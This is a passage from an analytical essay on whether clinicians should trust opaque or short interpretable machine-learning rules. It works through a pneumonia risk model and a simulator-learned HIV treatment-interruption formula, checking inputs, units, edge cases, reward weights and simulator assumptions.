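| Question | Pneumonia model | HIV formula | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Lowers the predicted risk of patients with asthma | Picks the drug combination with the highest √E′ / ln(T₁′) | Reading it |
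| Why did the algorithm learn it? | Those patients had gone straight to intensive care | It had the best average score on simulated patients, given the chosen reward | Knowing how the data, or the simulator and reward, came about |
| Does following it cause benefit? | Probably not, if it sends patients with asthma home | Unknown | Comparing patients treated by the rule with similar patients treated otherwise, ideally at random |

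Reading the rule answers only the question in the first row. In the pneumonia model, the asthma term was a negative number, and people who knew where the hospital had sent patients with asthma explained why. Caruana and colleagues state that their model "is not causal" and that experts have to infer the causes behind its scores. The question in the last row can be answered even when the others can't, because a randomised trial could show that an opaque rule saves lives even if nobody knew how it worked.

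For repeated decisions, reading the rule may not be enough to answer even the first row in full. The HIV formula determines the choice for only one five-day period, so a reader has to run the simulator to find out how many months a patient would spend on drugs.

### Overriding a rule and answering for it

A doctor often knows something about a patient that is not in the database. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such information is hard to combine with an opaque model's output. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The score does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to weigh that separately, but she suspects that many do not know it is missing, as they would if they could see the formula. Likewise, a doctor who reads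 the HIV formula can see that it has no term for missed tablets or drug-resistant virus, and has a definite reason to depart from it when either matters.

Part of this benefit is available without a readable rule. The supplier of an opaque model can publish a list of its inputs, which shows whether the model was given a fact, but not how much that fact affected the output. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. A doctor could then check what the model would recommend if the patient's kidney function were slightly better. This shows the answer for one patient at a time, whereas a short rule shows it for all patients. A doctor who overrides a recommendation for a stated reason can still be wrong, and only experiments can show how often overrides help.

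Rudin also argues that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries, and she notes that at an error rate of 1% per entry, over half of the forms would contain at least one mistake. For 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. A single mistake can matter more in a short rule, though. If a rule uses only a CD4 count and a body weight, one mistyped digit can change the treatment.

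Responsibility and consent raise a different problem. A doctor who stops a patient's drugs should be able to give a reason, and the patient needs one in order to agree. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors would seem to have a professional duty to match their verdicts to those of systems whose calculations nobody can meaningfully follow. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) finds that people sometimes overestimate these problems, but that better explanations would help doctors and patients make informed choices together.

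For consent, however, evidence of benefit usually matters more than a readable calculation, because much of what a patient needs to know is how similar people fared with and without the treatment. After a good trial, a doctor could answer that even for an opaque rule. With the HIV formula, the doctor could recite all five symbols but still tell the patient nothing about the risk of stopping.

Fair allocation is an exception. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is refused one has a claim to know the criteria, and evidence that the system works well on average does not satisfy that claim. In this case they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were less accurate, to keep the procedure fair.

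### The trouble with after-the-fact explanations

Rudin objects to the compromise of keeping an opaque model and adding an explanation, because the explanation cannot match the model perfectly. If it did, the hospital could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the doctor does not know which patients those are.

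An explanation can also match a model's predictions fairly well without describing how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin uses, so an explanation based on race might reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never used race.

Explanations of image models have a similar weakness. They are often heat maps that highlight the parts of the picture the model relied on. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute. In medicine, Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports a study in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a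 quite different explanation. They say the user gains "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how such failures can mislead people making decisions about individual patients. Recent reviews suggest the problem persists. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among the continuing faults in explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found no study that had thoroughly tested its explanations with clinicians.

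Even a flawed explanation can expose a major fault in a model. Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was responding to the word "portable" on the image, which identified the equipment rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. She thinks an explanation would have revealed this. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers can use explanations to generate ideas for testing. Relying on an explanation is much riskier when a doctor is making a decision about an individual patient.

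Rudin and the critics of explanations agree on most of this but draw different conclusions. Rudin would replace the opaque model with an interpretable one. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a requirement. Their evidence concerns explanations added to opaque models, so it does not count against a rule short enough to read. Babic and colleagues say that interpretable models are not their main target.

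### The case for judging a rule by its results

One argument against insisting on an interpretable rule is that medicine accepts drugs on the basis of results and should accept algorithms on the same terms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Babic and colleagues point out that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the regulator and other experts to have examined them. Some medical theories that everyone understood also turned out to be false. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

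*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) replies that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects arguments from both sides, including the reply that a drug's effect in a trial often carries over to ordinary care, whereas a model can perform much worse at another hospital in the same city.

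The pneumonia data show how that could happen. A tablet has the same contents everywhere, but a hospital that entered a normal heart rate as 80 instead of zero would be using the model on values for which it had no training data. Someone who had seen the heart-rate graph would know to check how the hospital records normal heart rates before installing the model.

The comparison with drugs also depends on how the rule was tested. Doctors accept drugs on the basis of randomised trials, while developers usually test algorithms on past patients. The pneumonia networks did well on that test. Validation at a second hospital would not have exposed their error about asthma if that hospital also sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A trial in which doctors used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have exposed it, but would also have harmed some of the patients sent home.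 The argument from drugs is strong for an opaque rule that has passed such a trial, but a rule without one is like a drug that nobody has tested on patients.

#### When the simpler rule performs worse

*Stop comparing spells* (2026) defends interpretability, but gives an example where choosing the interpretable model might mean missing more cases. Two models predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements with a known physiological role and detects 75% of arrests. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully follow and detects 85%. The paper's first answer is that such gaps often arise because researchers have put too little work into the interpretable alternative.

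Rudin has evidence for that answer. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. In Florida data, three if-then rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black-box model.

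Her claim mainly concerns data made up of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure. Babic and colleagues stress that images and genetic sequences are harder. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), which favours interpretable models, accepts that simple scores may lack accuracy on complex data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends interpretable models as the first choice for high-stakes decisions, except where relationships are highly nonlinear or involve complex interactions. The HIV simulator has only six meaningful quantities, yet its equations are nonlinear, and the best short formula scored 10% below the opaque rule.

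The cardiac arrest example also leaves out false alarms. A model can detect more arrests by sounding the alarm more often, but nurses who answer many false alarms may become slower to respond to real ones. Patients' outcomes depend on how well the staff do with the model, so a less accurate rule that they apply sensibly could save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore or follow blindly. This is a claim about staff behaviour, and it needs evidence. If the gap in detection remains after a serious attempt to build an interpretable model and a test with real staff, then insisting on the interpretable model means missing ten more arrests in every hundred.

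#### Plausible stories

People are also tempted to explain why a readable rule works, as Maes and colleagues do with the HIV formula. They say it boosts the cytotoxic T cells without adding too many of the CD4 cells in which the virus multiplies. They write that results like this "may be of major interest for the medical community".

Their explanation is reasonable, but so is another. In the simulator, drugs protect healthy CD4 cells, so options with more drugs tend to lead to a higher T₁′. Dividing by ln(T₁′) therefore slightly lowers those options' scores. Perhaps this only helps the rule stop the drugs sooner and avoid the penalty for using them. The search included E′ alone and did not select it, so the CD4 term probably does improve the rule's performance. But the formula is the same under either explanation, and Maes and colleagues report no experiment that would distinguish them.

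*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Babic and colleagues link the same habit to the many treatments that doctors adopted and later abandoned. Opaque models don't prevent this, since people make up stories about heat maps too. A short formula at least makes it clear what to test. A researcher could rerun the simulator with the drug penalty set to zero and see whether the search still puts CD4 cells in the denominator. The result would show which story holds in the simulator, but not whether either holds in patients.

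### When each position is stronger

The case for accepting an opaque rule is strongest when the rule has been tested in a randomised trial. Where a trial is impossible, reading the rule is one of the few ways left to check it. Reading cannot replace a trial, so clinicians may still be right not to use a rule that looks sensible but lacks evidence.

A hospital can learn from results sooner when a decision arises often. If software reads hundreds of heart tracings a day, the hospital soon has enough outcomes to measure the software's errors, and a small gain in accuracy helps many patients. A harmful rule for a decision that arises ten times a year could stay in use for a long time before the hospital had enough outcomes to detect the harm, so inspecting the rule beforehand is more valuable.

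It also matters whether doctors can undo a wrong choice. They can usually change a blood-pressure tablet at the next visit, but a patient sent home with severe pneumonia may not come back in time. Some decisions are harder to reverse than they look. In the SMART study, interrupting HIV treatment raised the risk of serious illness and death, even though patients could restart the drugs.

The last consideration is how much relevant information the doctor has that the rule does not use. Babic and colleagues put accuracy first for a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm from electrocardiograms, because the recording contains most of the relevant evidence and a cardiologist can look at the same trace. A decision to pause HIV treatment depends on much that the six simulated quantities do not include, such as whether the patient will restart the tablets when asked,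 so the doctor needs to see what the rule leaves out.

Rudin proposes two policies. The stricter would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. A hospital committee can adopt the milder policy itself by asking the supplier for those figures.

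*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compared an opaque model, a readable score and the tool already in use for predicting falls in hospital. The opaque model predicted best, but the readable score still did substantially better than the existing tool. All three could be compared directly because hospitals record who falls. Treatment rules can't be compared this way, so the committee would be comparing estimates, and the uncertainty in those can easily exceed the difference between the rules.

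## Reading a formula before trusting it

A clinician can read the best short formula for switching HIV drugs, √E′ / ln(T₁′), in a few seconds and check it in an afternoon with a calculator, the simulator's published equations and a laboratory report. The check can reveal several serious problems before anyone uses the formula to treat a patient.

For a patient in the simulator's "unhealthy" state, with 164 healthy CD4 cells per microlitre of blood, the clinic would have to do the following every five days.

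1. Enter the patient's six quantities into the simulator.
2. Run the equations forward five days under each of the four drug combinations.
3. From each run, read off E′, the predicted number of cytotoxic T cells per millilitre, and T₁′, the predicted number of healthy CD4 cells per millilitre.
4. Divide the square root of E′ by the natural logarithm of T₁′.
5. Give the combination with the highest result until the next visit.

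Without drugs this patient stays in the same state, so E′ is 24 and T₁′ is 163,573. The score for giving no drugs is therefore 4.90 / 12.0, or 0.41, and the patient gets drugs if any other combination scores higher.

### Can the clinic supply the inputs?

The formula contains only two variables, but the simulator needs all six quantities to predict those two. Clinics routinely measure only the free virus and part of one other quantity.

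| Quantity in the simulator | Nearest available test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy CD4 T cells | CD4 count | Includes infected cells |
| Infected CD4 T cells | Research assays | No routine test |
| Healthy macrophages | None in routine use | Macrophages live mainly in tissues |
| Infected macrophages | None in routine use | The same |
| Free virus | Viral load | None |
| Cytotoxic T cells that attack HIV | CD8 count | Includes T cells that attack other infections |

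The macrophage rows are also doubtful because it is unclear what a laboratory should count. Adams and colleagues say only that their second population of cells "potentially" represents macrophages.

In 2006 Ernst and colleagues wrote that the technology of the time could not distinguish healthy CD4 cells from infected ones. This is still true in routine care. The standard CD4 count uses flow cytometry, in which fluorescent antibodies attach to molecules such as CD3 and CD4 on the cell's surface and a machine counts the cells that light up (*CD4+ T Lymphocytes*, 2026). Those molecules identify the type of cell, but not whether it contains HIV.

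Researchers have looked for a surface molecule that distinguishes infected cells from uninfected ones. Chen, Berkhout and Pasternak (2025), in *Phenotyping Viral Reservoirs to Reveal HIV-1 Hiding Places*, conclude that no marker or combination of markers can effectively separate the two in people on treatment. One of the better candidates, an adhesion molecule called VLA-4, appeared on 74% of the cells that produced a viral protein after stimulation, but also on 35% of those that did not. This difference helps little because infected cells are so rare. If one cell in 2,000 were infected, only about one in 950 of the cells carrying VLA-4 would be. *Single-cell characterization of the gastrointestinal HIV reservoir reveals heterogeneous cellular phenotypes* (2025) also notes that studies have agreed on few differences between infected and uninfected cells.

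Research laboratories can now count infected cells by detecting the virus's RNA instead. The assay in *Flow Cytometric Quantification of HIV-1-Infected Cells* (Man, Geijtenbeek and Kootstra, 2025) uses fluorescent probes that bind to HIV RNA inside the cell. It takes two days and two to five million cells per sample, and it does not distinguish intact from defective virus. The assay is too slow and laborious for a decision every five days, but it removes the absolute barrier that Ernst and colleagues described.

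The assay results also cast doubt on the simulator. In people with detectable virus, Man and colleagues found between 103 and 892 cells per million CD4 cells with the longer HIV transcripts that indicate active infection. The simulator's "unhealthy" state has about 68,000 per million. The comparison is rough, because those people may have had less advanced infections and the assay may miss some infected cells. But at this patient's CD4 count, even 892 per million is only 157 infected cells per millilitre, compared with 11,945 in the simulator. A clinic that obtained the measurement could not expect a sensible forecast from entering it directly into the simulator.

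If the clinic counted all this patient's CD4 cells as healthy, ln(T₁) in the formula would rise by less than 1%. The error would matter much more in the forecast, because infected cells determine how much virus the simulated patient produces and how fast the cytotoxic T cells multiply.

### Which way each term pushes, and how hard

A clinician would expect the formula to favour treatments that lead to a higher CD4 count. *Laboratory Testing*, part of the American HIV treatment guidelines, describes the CD4 count as the most important laboratory indicator of immune function, and a low count before treatment as the strongest predictor of disease progression and death. But T₁′ is in the formula's denominator, so a higher count lowers the score. If two drug combinations led to the same number of cytotoxic T cells, the patient would get the one that left fewer healthy CD4 cells.

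Maes and colleagues attribute the surprising direction to the virus multiplying in CD4 cells. This explanation is correct in the simulator, where the number of new infections each day is proportional to the number of healthy CD4 cells. But CD4 cells also help to direct the immune response, and the equations leave this out. The growth of cytotoxic T cells depends only on how many cells are infected, and a simulated patient whose CD4 count falls to 20 does not catch another infection. Because CD4 cells in the simulator help the virus multiply without protecting the patient, the explanation may hold only there.

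How much the CD4 term matters depends on which states are compared. Between the "unhealthy" and "healthy" states, the score rises from 0.41 to 43.1. Nearly all of this rise comes from the cytotoxic T cells, whose square root increases 121-fold, while the logarithm of the CD4 count increases by only 15%. A reader who saw only this comparison might conclude that the CD4 term has little effect in general.

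The clinic, though, chooses between four forecasts of one patient's state five days ahead, and these differ much less than those two states do. Even at the most favourable level of infection, an established population of cytotoxic T cells grows by only about 17% in five days, which raises its square root by 8%.

A reader can estimate a drug's effect on the CD4 term from the equations. In the "unhealthy" state, the body makes 10,000 new CD4 cells per millilitre each day. The virus infects about 8,360 a day, and about 1,640 die of other causes. The reverse transcriptase inhibitor prevents 70% of those infections, so the count of healthy CD4 cells starts to rise by almost 5,900 a day. At that pace it would be 29,000 higher after five days, which would lower the score by 1.4%. To offset this, the drug would have to raise the cytotoxic T cell count by 2.8%, which is less than one cell per millilitre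 from a starting count of 24.

The CD4 term therefore counts slightly against effective treatment, and it can change the decision only in close cases. Reading the formula doesn't show how many cases are close, but the developers could find out by treating the same simulated patient with √E′ alone and counting the decisions that change. Maes and colleagues also suggest looking for features that the top-scoring formulas share, instead of studying only the winner. If some runners-up score almost as well but omit the CD4 count or put it in the numerator, a committee should be cautious about interpreting its place in the winning formula biologically.

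### Units

The simulator counts CD4 cells per millilitre, while clinics count them per microlitre. Using the wrong unit can change which treatment this formula chooses, as a hypothetical patient with two treatment options shows. In many other formulas, it would change every score by the same factor and so leave the choice the same.

| | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cytotoxic T cells per ml | 1,000 | 1,100 | |
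| Predicted healthy CD4 cells per microlitre | 200 | 300 | |
| Score with CD4 cells counted per ml | 2.59 | 2.63 | B |
| Score with CD4 cells counted per microlitre | 5.97 | 5.81 | A |

Option B has 10% more cytotoxic T cells than option A, which raises the top of the fraction by 4.9%. It also has 50% more CD4 cells, which adds 0.41 to the logarithm in either unit. If cells are counted per millilitre, the logarithm starts at 12.2, so adding 0.41 raises the bottom of the fraction by 3.3% and B scores higher. If they are counted per microlitre, the logarithm starts at 5.3, so adding 0.41 raises the bottom by 7.7% and A scores higher. The preferred option changes with the unit, even though the patient and the forecasts are the same in both rows.

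Two similar mistakes are harmless because they change every score by the same factor, which leaves the order unchanged. Counting the cytotoxic T cells per microlitre divides every score by about 32. Using a base-10 logarithm, an easy slip in a spreadsheet, multiplies every score by 2.3. A clinician can see this without algebra by calculating one example both ways.

The mistake is worse if it happens earlier, when someone enters the patient's details. Suppose a nurse copies "164" from a laboratory report in cells per microlitre into a simulator that uses cells per millilitre, where the correct entry is 163,573. The simulated patient starts with almost no CD4 cells but makes 10,000 per millilitre every day, so after five days the forecast is between 43 and 49 per microlitre, whichever drugs the patient gets. That count is believable for someone with advanced HIV, so nobody would suspect an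 error from the forecast alone. Software should show the unit beside every box and ask the user to confirm any entry that differs sharply from the last result.

### Extremes, ties and missing values

A formula can work well for typical patients and fail for unusual ones. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is undefined when T₁′ is 1. Just above 1 the score becomes very large, and below 1 it turns negative, so more cytotoxic T cells make an option look worse.

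If the clinic counts per millilitre, this hardly matters, because 1 cell per millilitre is a CD4 count of 0.001. If it counts per microlitre by mistake, this is dangerous, because patients with advanced AIDS can have counts below 10. Suppose two hypothetical options both lead to 24 cytotoxic T cells per millilitre. One leaves the patient with a CD4 count of 164 and scores 0.96. The other leaves a count of 2 and scores 7.07, so the patient gets the treatment that nearly wipes out their CD4 cells.

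Maes and colleagues discarded formulas that gave invalid results, but their check was unlikely to detect problems at very low CD4 counts. They tested the formulas on sample states in which each quantity lay between 1 and 1,000,000 per millilitre. If the samples were spread evenly over that range, only about one in 1,000 would have a CD4 count below 1 per microlitre (1,000 per millilitre).

Another useful extreme is a person without HIV, who in the simulator has 10 cytotoxic T cells and 1,000,000 healthy CD4 cells per millilitre and scores 0.23. A patient with a CD4 count in the AIDS range scores higher, at 0.41. The formula is for choosing between drugs for an infected patient, so it would be a mistake to display its score on a chart as a measure of health.

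When two options tie, Maes and colleagues choose between them at random. That is reasonable in a simulation, but clinicians would probably prefer to continue the current treatment. Exact ties should be rare with this formula unless the software rounds the scores. In the "unhealthy" state, the options' scores differ by a few hundredths at most, so rounding to one decimal place before comparing them could produce ties at visit after visit.

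There should be a rule for missing results. The simulator cannot run if any of its six quantities is blank, and filling the gap with a zero can be worse than stopping. In the pneumonia data, a zero stood for a normal heart rate. In the simulator, zeros for infected cells and virus would describe a cured patient, and the simulator would accept them. The safest rule is to make no recommendation when a result is missing, and to specify in advance what the patient takes in the meantime.

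### What the reward counts

All these checks concern the formula, but the search chose the formula because it earned a high reward. Ernst and colleagues write the reward as a cost for each five-day period, with a lower cost being better:

cost = 0.1 V + 20,000 ε₁² + 2,000 ε₂² − 1,000 E

V is the number of copies of free virus per millilitre, and E is the number of cytotoxic T cells per millilitre. ε₁ is 0.7 when the reverse transcriptase inhibitor is on, and ε₂ is 0.3 when the protease inhibitor is on. Each is zero when its drug is off.

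The formula sets an exchange rate between treatment and immune cells. Five days of the reverse transcriptase inhibitor subtracts 20,000 × 0.49, or 9,800 points, and five days of the protease inhibitor subtracts 2,000 × 0.09, or 180. The total, 9,980, is about what the formula adds for ten cytotoxic T cells per millilitre. A committee could ask its HIV doctors whether ten such cells are worth five days of side effects. They probably couldn't say, which is a reason to doubt that the exchange rate represents anybody's clinical judgement.

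The table below applies the reward to particular patients and reverses the sign of the cost, so higher is better. The last row is hypothetical and describes what modern treatment aims for, with no detectable virus and few cytotoxic T cells because they have little left to attack.

| Patient | Virus | Drugs | Cytotoxic T cells | Reward per five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HIV | 0 | 0 | +10,000 | 10,000 |
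| "Unhealthy", untreated | −6,392 | 0 | +24,000 | 17,608 |
| "Healthy", untreated | −42 | 0 | +353,108,000 | 353 million |
| Virus fully suppressed by both drugs, 10 cytotoxic T cells per ml | 0 | −9,980 | +10,000 | 20 |

Under this reward, an untreated patient with a CD4 count of 164 scores higher than a person without HIV, and nearly 900 times as high as a patient doing well on treatment. Any doctor would rank the untreated patient last. The algorithms never had to choose between these outcomes, because they started with an infected patient and the two simulated drugs are too weak to suppress the virus completely. But a hospital that updated the simulator with modern drugs and kept this reward could get a rule that favours leaving patients untreated.

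The third row shows that the algorithms were really optimizing for time in the "healthy" state. One five-day period in that state adds as many points as giving both drugs for 484 years would subtract. Giving both drugs throughout the 1,500-day test would lower a patient's discounted total by only about half a million points, which is no more than the rounding in the formula's published score of 3,744 million.

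Side effects and expense therefore had almost no influence on which formula was selected, although Adams and colleagues included the drug terms to represent them. The learned rule stops the drugs because, in the simulator, cytotoxic T cells need some infected cells to stimulate them. The small size of the drug penalty also counts against one possible explanation of the CD4 term, that it helps the rule avoid that penalty.

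#### Where the weights came from

Adams and colleagues chose the weights to balance the virus, the drugs and the immune cells, which they explain are "on different scales". This is sensible when setting up a calculation, but the reason is numerical rather than medical. The balance also disappears once the cytotoxic T cells start to multiply.

The weights also changed between papers. Adams and colleagues gave both drugs a weight of 20,000, which subtracts 1,800 points for five days of the protease inhibitor. Ernst and colleagues gave that drug a tenth of the weight, 2,000, and referred readers to the earlier paper for the reasoning behind the penalty. The change makes little difference to the total here, but if side effects counted for more in the reward, a factor of ten could decide which drug patients received.

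The penalty for using a drug grows with the square of ε, which measures how well the drug works, so the formula penalizes a better drug more even if it has no side effects. A reverse transcriptase inhibitor that blocked 95% of infections would incur a penalty of 18,050 points, almost twice that of the one in the simulator. The squares probably come from the first part of the paper by Adams and colleagues, where ε could take any value up to its maximum and so acted like an adjustable dose. When drugs are simply on or off, the squared terms no longer represent a dose.

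Death, illness and the CD4 count do not appear in the reward. No simulated patient can die, so the reward did not penalise schedules that would kill a real one. Adams and colleagues chose to leave out the CD4 count. They cite other researchers who had aimed to maximise it while limiting the burden of treatment, but their own reward uses cytotoxic T cells to stand for a patient's future health. A year later, Adams, Banks and colleagues (2005), working with clinicians, wrote that the correlates of immune protection in HIV, meaning the measurements that show a patient is protected, "remain largely unknown".

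Ernst and colleagues expected this difficulty with real patients. In a simulation, they could adjust the reward by trial and error until the results looked right, but that would be unacceptable in a clinic. They write that they would need medical expertise to define the problem properly. A clinician reading a learned rule should ask whether anyone with that expertise has since helped define the problem.

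### The formulas that need no forecast

With a formula that uses only the patient's current state, the clinic would not have to run a simulator at every visit. The formulas of this kind that Maes and colleagues found scored far worse than those that need a simulator, but they show how much a few lines of algebra can simplify a rule.

The best formula with five symbols is (T₁* − T₂) × ε₁, where T₁* is the number of infected CD4 cells and T₂ is the number of healthy macrophages. With the reverse transcriptase inhibitor off, ε₁ is zero and so is the score. With it on, the score is 0.7 times the difference between the two cell counts, which is above zero only if the difference is positive. Under this rule, a patient gets the reverse transcriptase inhibitor when infected CD4 cells outnumber healthy macrophages, and a coin toss decides whether they get the protease inhibitor.

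The second half of that sentence is easy to miss because the protease inhibitor does not appear in the formula. Over the 300 decisions in the test, the patient would start or stop the drug about 150 times. A pharmacist who saw the rule written as a prescription would object.

The best formula with six symbols, 1 / (ε₁ − T₂/T₁*), is nearly the same rule, although it looks quite different. Trying both values of ε₁ shows this.

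- With the drug off, the score is −T₁*/T₂, which is always negative.
- With the drug on, the score is positive if T₂/T₁* is less than 0.7, so the patient gets the drug.
- If T₂/T₁* is more than 0.7, the score with the drug on is also negative, and further below zero than the score with it off. The patient does not get the drug.

The patient therefore gets the reverse transcriptase inhibitor when there are more than about 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7) times as many infected CD4 cells as healthy macrophages. Whether the patient gets the protease inhibitor is again random.

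The threshold of 1.43 comes from the simulator, which records a drug as 0.7 when it is on. Hospital software usually records it as 1, which would lower the threshold to 1. A patient with 600 infected CD4 cells and 500 healthy macrophages per millilitre would then get a drug that the original rule withholds. The five-symbol formula gives the same treatment with either coding. Both formulas compare two numbers that no routine test can supply, so neither is usable even without the simulator.

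### How to read any short rule

These checks can also be applied to scores that hospitals already use. Since 2018, the UK has had a national algorithm that estimates how much each patient on the waiting list would benefit from a donor liver when one becomes available. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the algorithm appears to discriminate by age, and some younger patients seem unable to receive a transplant however ill they are. In a 2023 letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison had already argued for transparency about such results.

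Someone could look for this pattern by entering a young patient's details into a score calculator, making the illness steadily worse, and seeing whether the score ever gets high enough for an offer. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Average results like these might not reveal the pattern, because a scheme can help patients as a whole and still shut out some of them.

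A clinician and a developer can read a rule together in the following order, starting with the reward because a serious fault there can make the remaining steps unnecessary.

1. Write the reward as exchange rates, such as days on a drug per unit of benefit. Then use it to score a patient who dies, one who recovers and one who does well on the usual treatment. If it puts them in the wrong order, ask the developer to correct it and learn the rule again.
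2. Rewrite the rule as an instruction that a nurse could follow. Include every treatment on offer, even those that the rule does not mention.
3. Beside each input, write the test that supplies it and how long the result takes. If the rule needs a forecast, list what the forecast needs too. Where no test exists, ask how the rule performs with the nearest substitute.
4. Raise one input at a time and see whether the recommendation changes in the direction that a clinician would expect. Ask the developer to explain each surprise and to name an experiment that could prove the explanation wrong.
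5. Score all the treatment options for a few realistic patients, and work out how much each term contributes to the gap between the best option and the next. Ask for the runner-up rules, to see whether the same terms appear in them.
6. Repeat one calculation with the units and drug codes that the hospital's own system uses. If the choice changes, have the software convert them automatically.
7. Try the highest and lowest values that the clinic has seen, then a zero, a blank and a tie. Decide what staff should do in each case.
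8. Enter pairs of patients who differ only in age, sex or another characteristic that should not decide their care. Look for anyone who could never qualify for a treatment, however great the need.

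## Checking the rule's assumptions against real patients

A rule can pass all eight checks and still harm patients if the simulator behind it models the disease incorrectly. A committee should therefore list the simulator's assumptions and compare them with what happened when doctors interrupted treatment in real patients. For HIV, most of that evidence was available before Maes and colleagues published their formula.

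### What the simulator assumes and omits

| | In the simulator | In a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the drugs | Can lead to lasting control of the virus | The virus usually returns |
| Patients | All follow the same equations at the same rates | Differ in immune response, type of virus and absorption of drugs |
| Measurements | Six exact values every five days | A few tests every few months, with some error |
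| Doses | Patients take every one | Patients miss some, and pharmacies run out |
| Resistance | The virus never changes | Mutations can make a drug useless |
| Illness | None | Opportunistic disease; heart, kidney and liver disease; death |

Ernst and colleagues suggested accounting for differences between patients by adding facts such as general health and any drug-resistant strains to the state. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) instead used simulated patients whose infections developed differently. Its algorithm drew on earlier patients to find a good schedule for a new one after a single simulated course of treatment. But the goal was still to move each patient from the "unhealthy" state to the "healthy" one, which assumes that every patient has a "healthy" state to reach.

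Treatment interruptions are often unplanned. *Randomized Trial of Time-Limited Interruptions of Protease Inhibitor-Based Antiretroviral Therapy* cites a rate of 12.8 interruptions per 100 person-years in routine care in sub-Saharan Africa (one person-year is one person followed for one year). Possible causes include pharmacy shortages, power cuts that affect stored drugs, conflict and stigma.

The simulator's lack of resistance matters more, because interrupting treatment can cause resistance. Drugs leave the body at different speeds. If a patient stops them all on the same day, the slowest can be the only one left in the blood, and a virus that multiplies in the presence of one drug tends to become resistant to it. *Sensitive Assessment of the Virologic Outcomes* describes this risk for non-nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitors, which persist longest and which a single mutation can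 usually defeat. In the simulator, a drug's effect ends the moment the patient stops taking it.

Two of the simulator's four treatment options also deliberately expose the virus to a single drug. One schedule that Adams and colleagues calculated withholds the protease inhibitor more often than the other drug, especially between days 300 and 500. They cite another model in which the virus can mutate, but their own equations contain a single, unchanging strain, so an algorithm trained on those equations cannot learn to avoid resistance.

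### The assumption the schedule depends on most

The learned schedule stops both drugs for good after about 380 days. Missed doses or inexact counts might make it fail for some patients. If patients could not reach a state in which the virus stays controlled without drugs, the schedule would fail for all of them, because the virus would return after the drugs stopped.

A small change to the equations removes that state. When there are x infected cells per millilitre, the cytotoxic T cells already present multiply at this daily rate:

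0.3x / (x + 100) − 0.25x / (x + 500) − 0.1

The first term is the birth of new T cells, the second is the damage heavy infection does to them, and the third is their natural death. With the published values, the rate peaks at about +0.031 a day. Reducing the 0.3 to 0.25 lowers the peak to −0.0045, so the T cells die faster than they multiply at every level of infection. The model also supplies one new T cell per millilitre each day, but that could sustain only about 220 of them, compared with 353,108 in the "healthy" state, and so few would kill almost no infected cells.

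Reducing one number by one-sixth therefore makes a schedule that works for every simulated patient fail for all of them. Adams and colleagues do not mark that number as an estimate from human data. Ernst and colleagues found that, even with the published value, relatively few starting conditions lead to the "healthy" state without drugs.

Mancini, Castiglione and colleagues (2012) got a different answer from another simulator in *HIV Reservoirs and Immune Surveillance Evasion Cause the Failure of Structured Treatment*. They modelled infection inside the lymph nodes and included reservoirs, the cells in which HIV survives treatment. Interruptions failed even if the virus never became resistant. Neither simulator can settle whether people can learn to control HIV by stopping and restarting their drugs, which would take trials in patients.

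### Repeated interruption in the Swiss-Spanish trial

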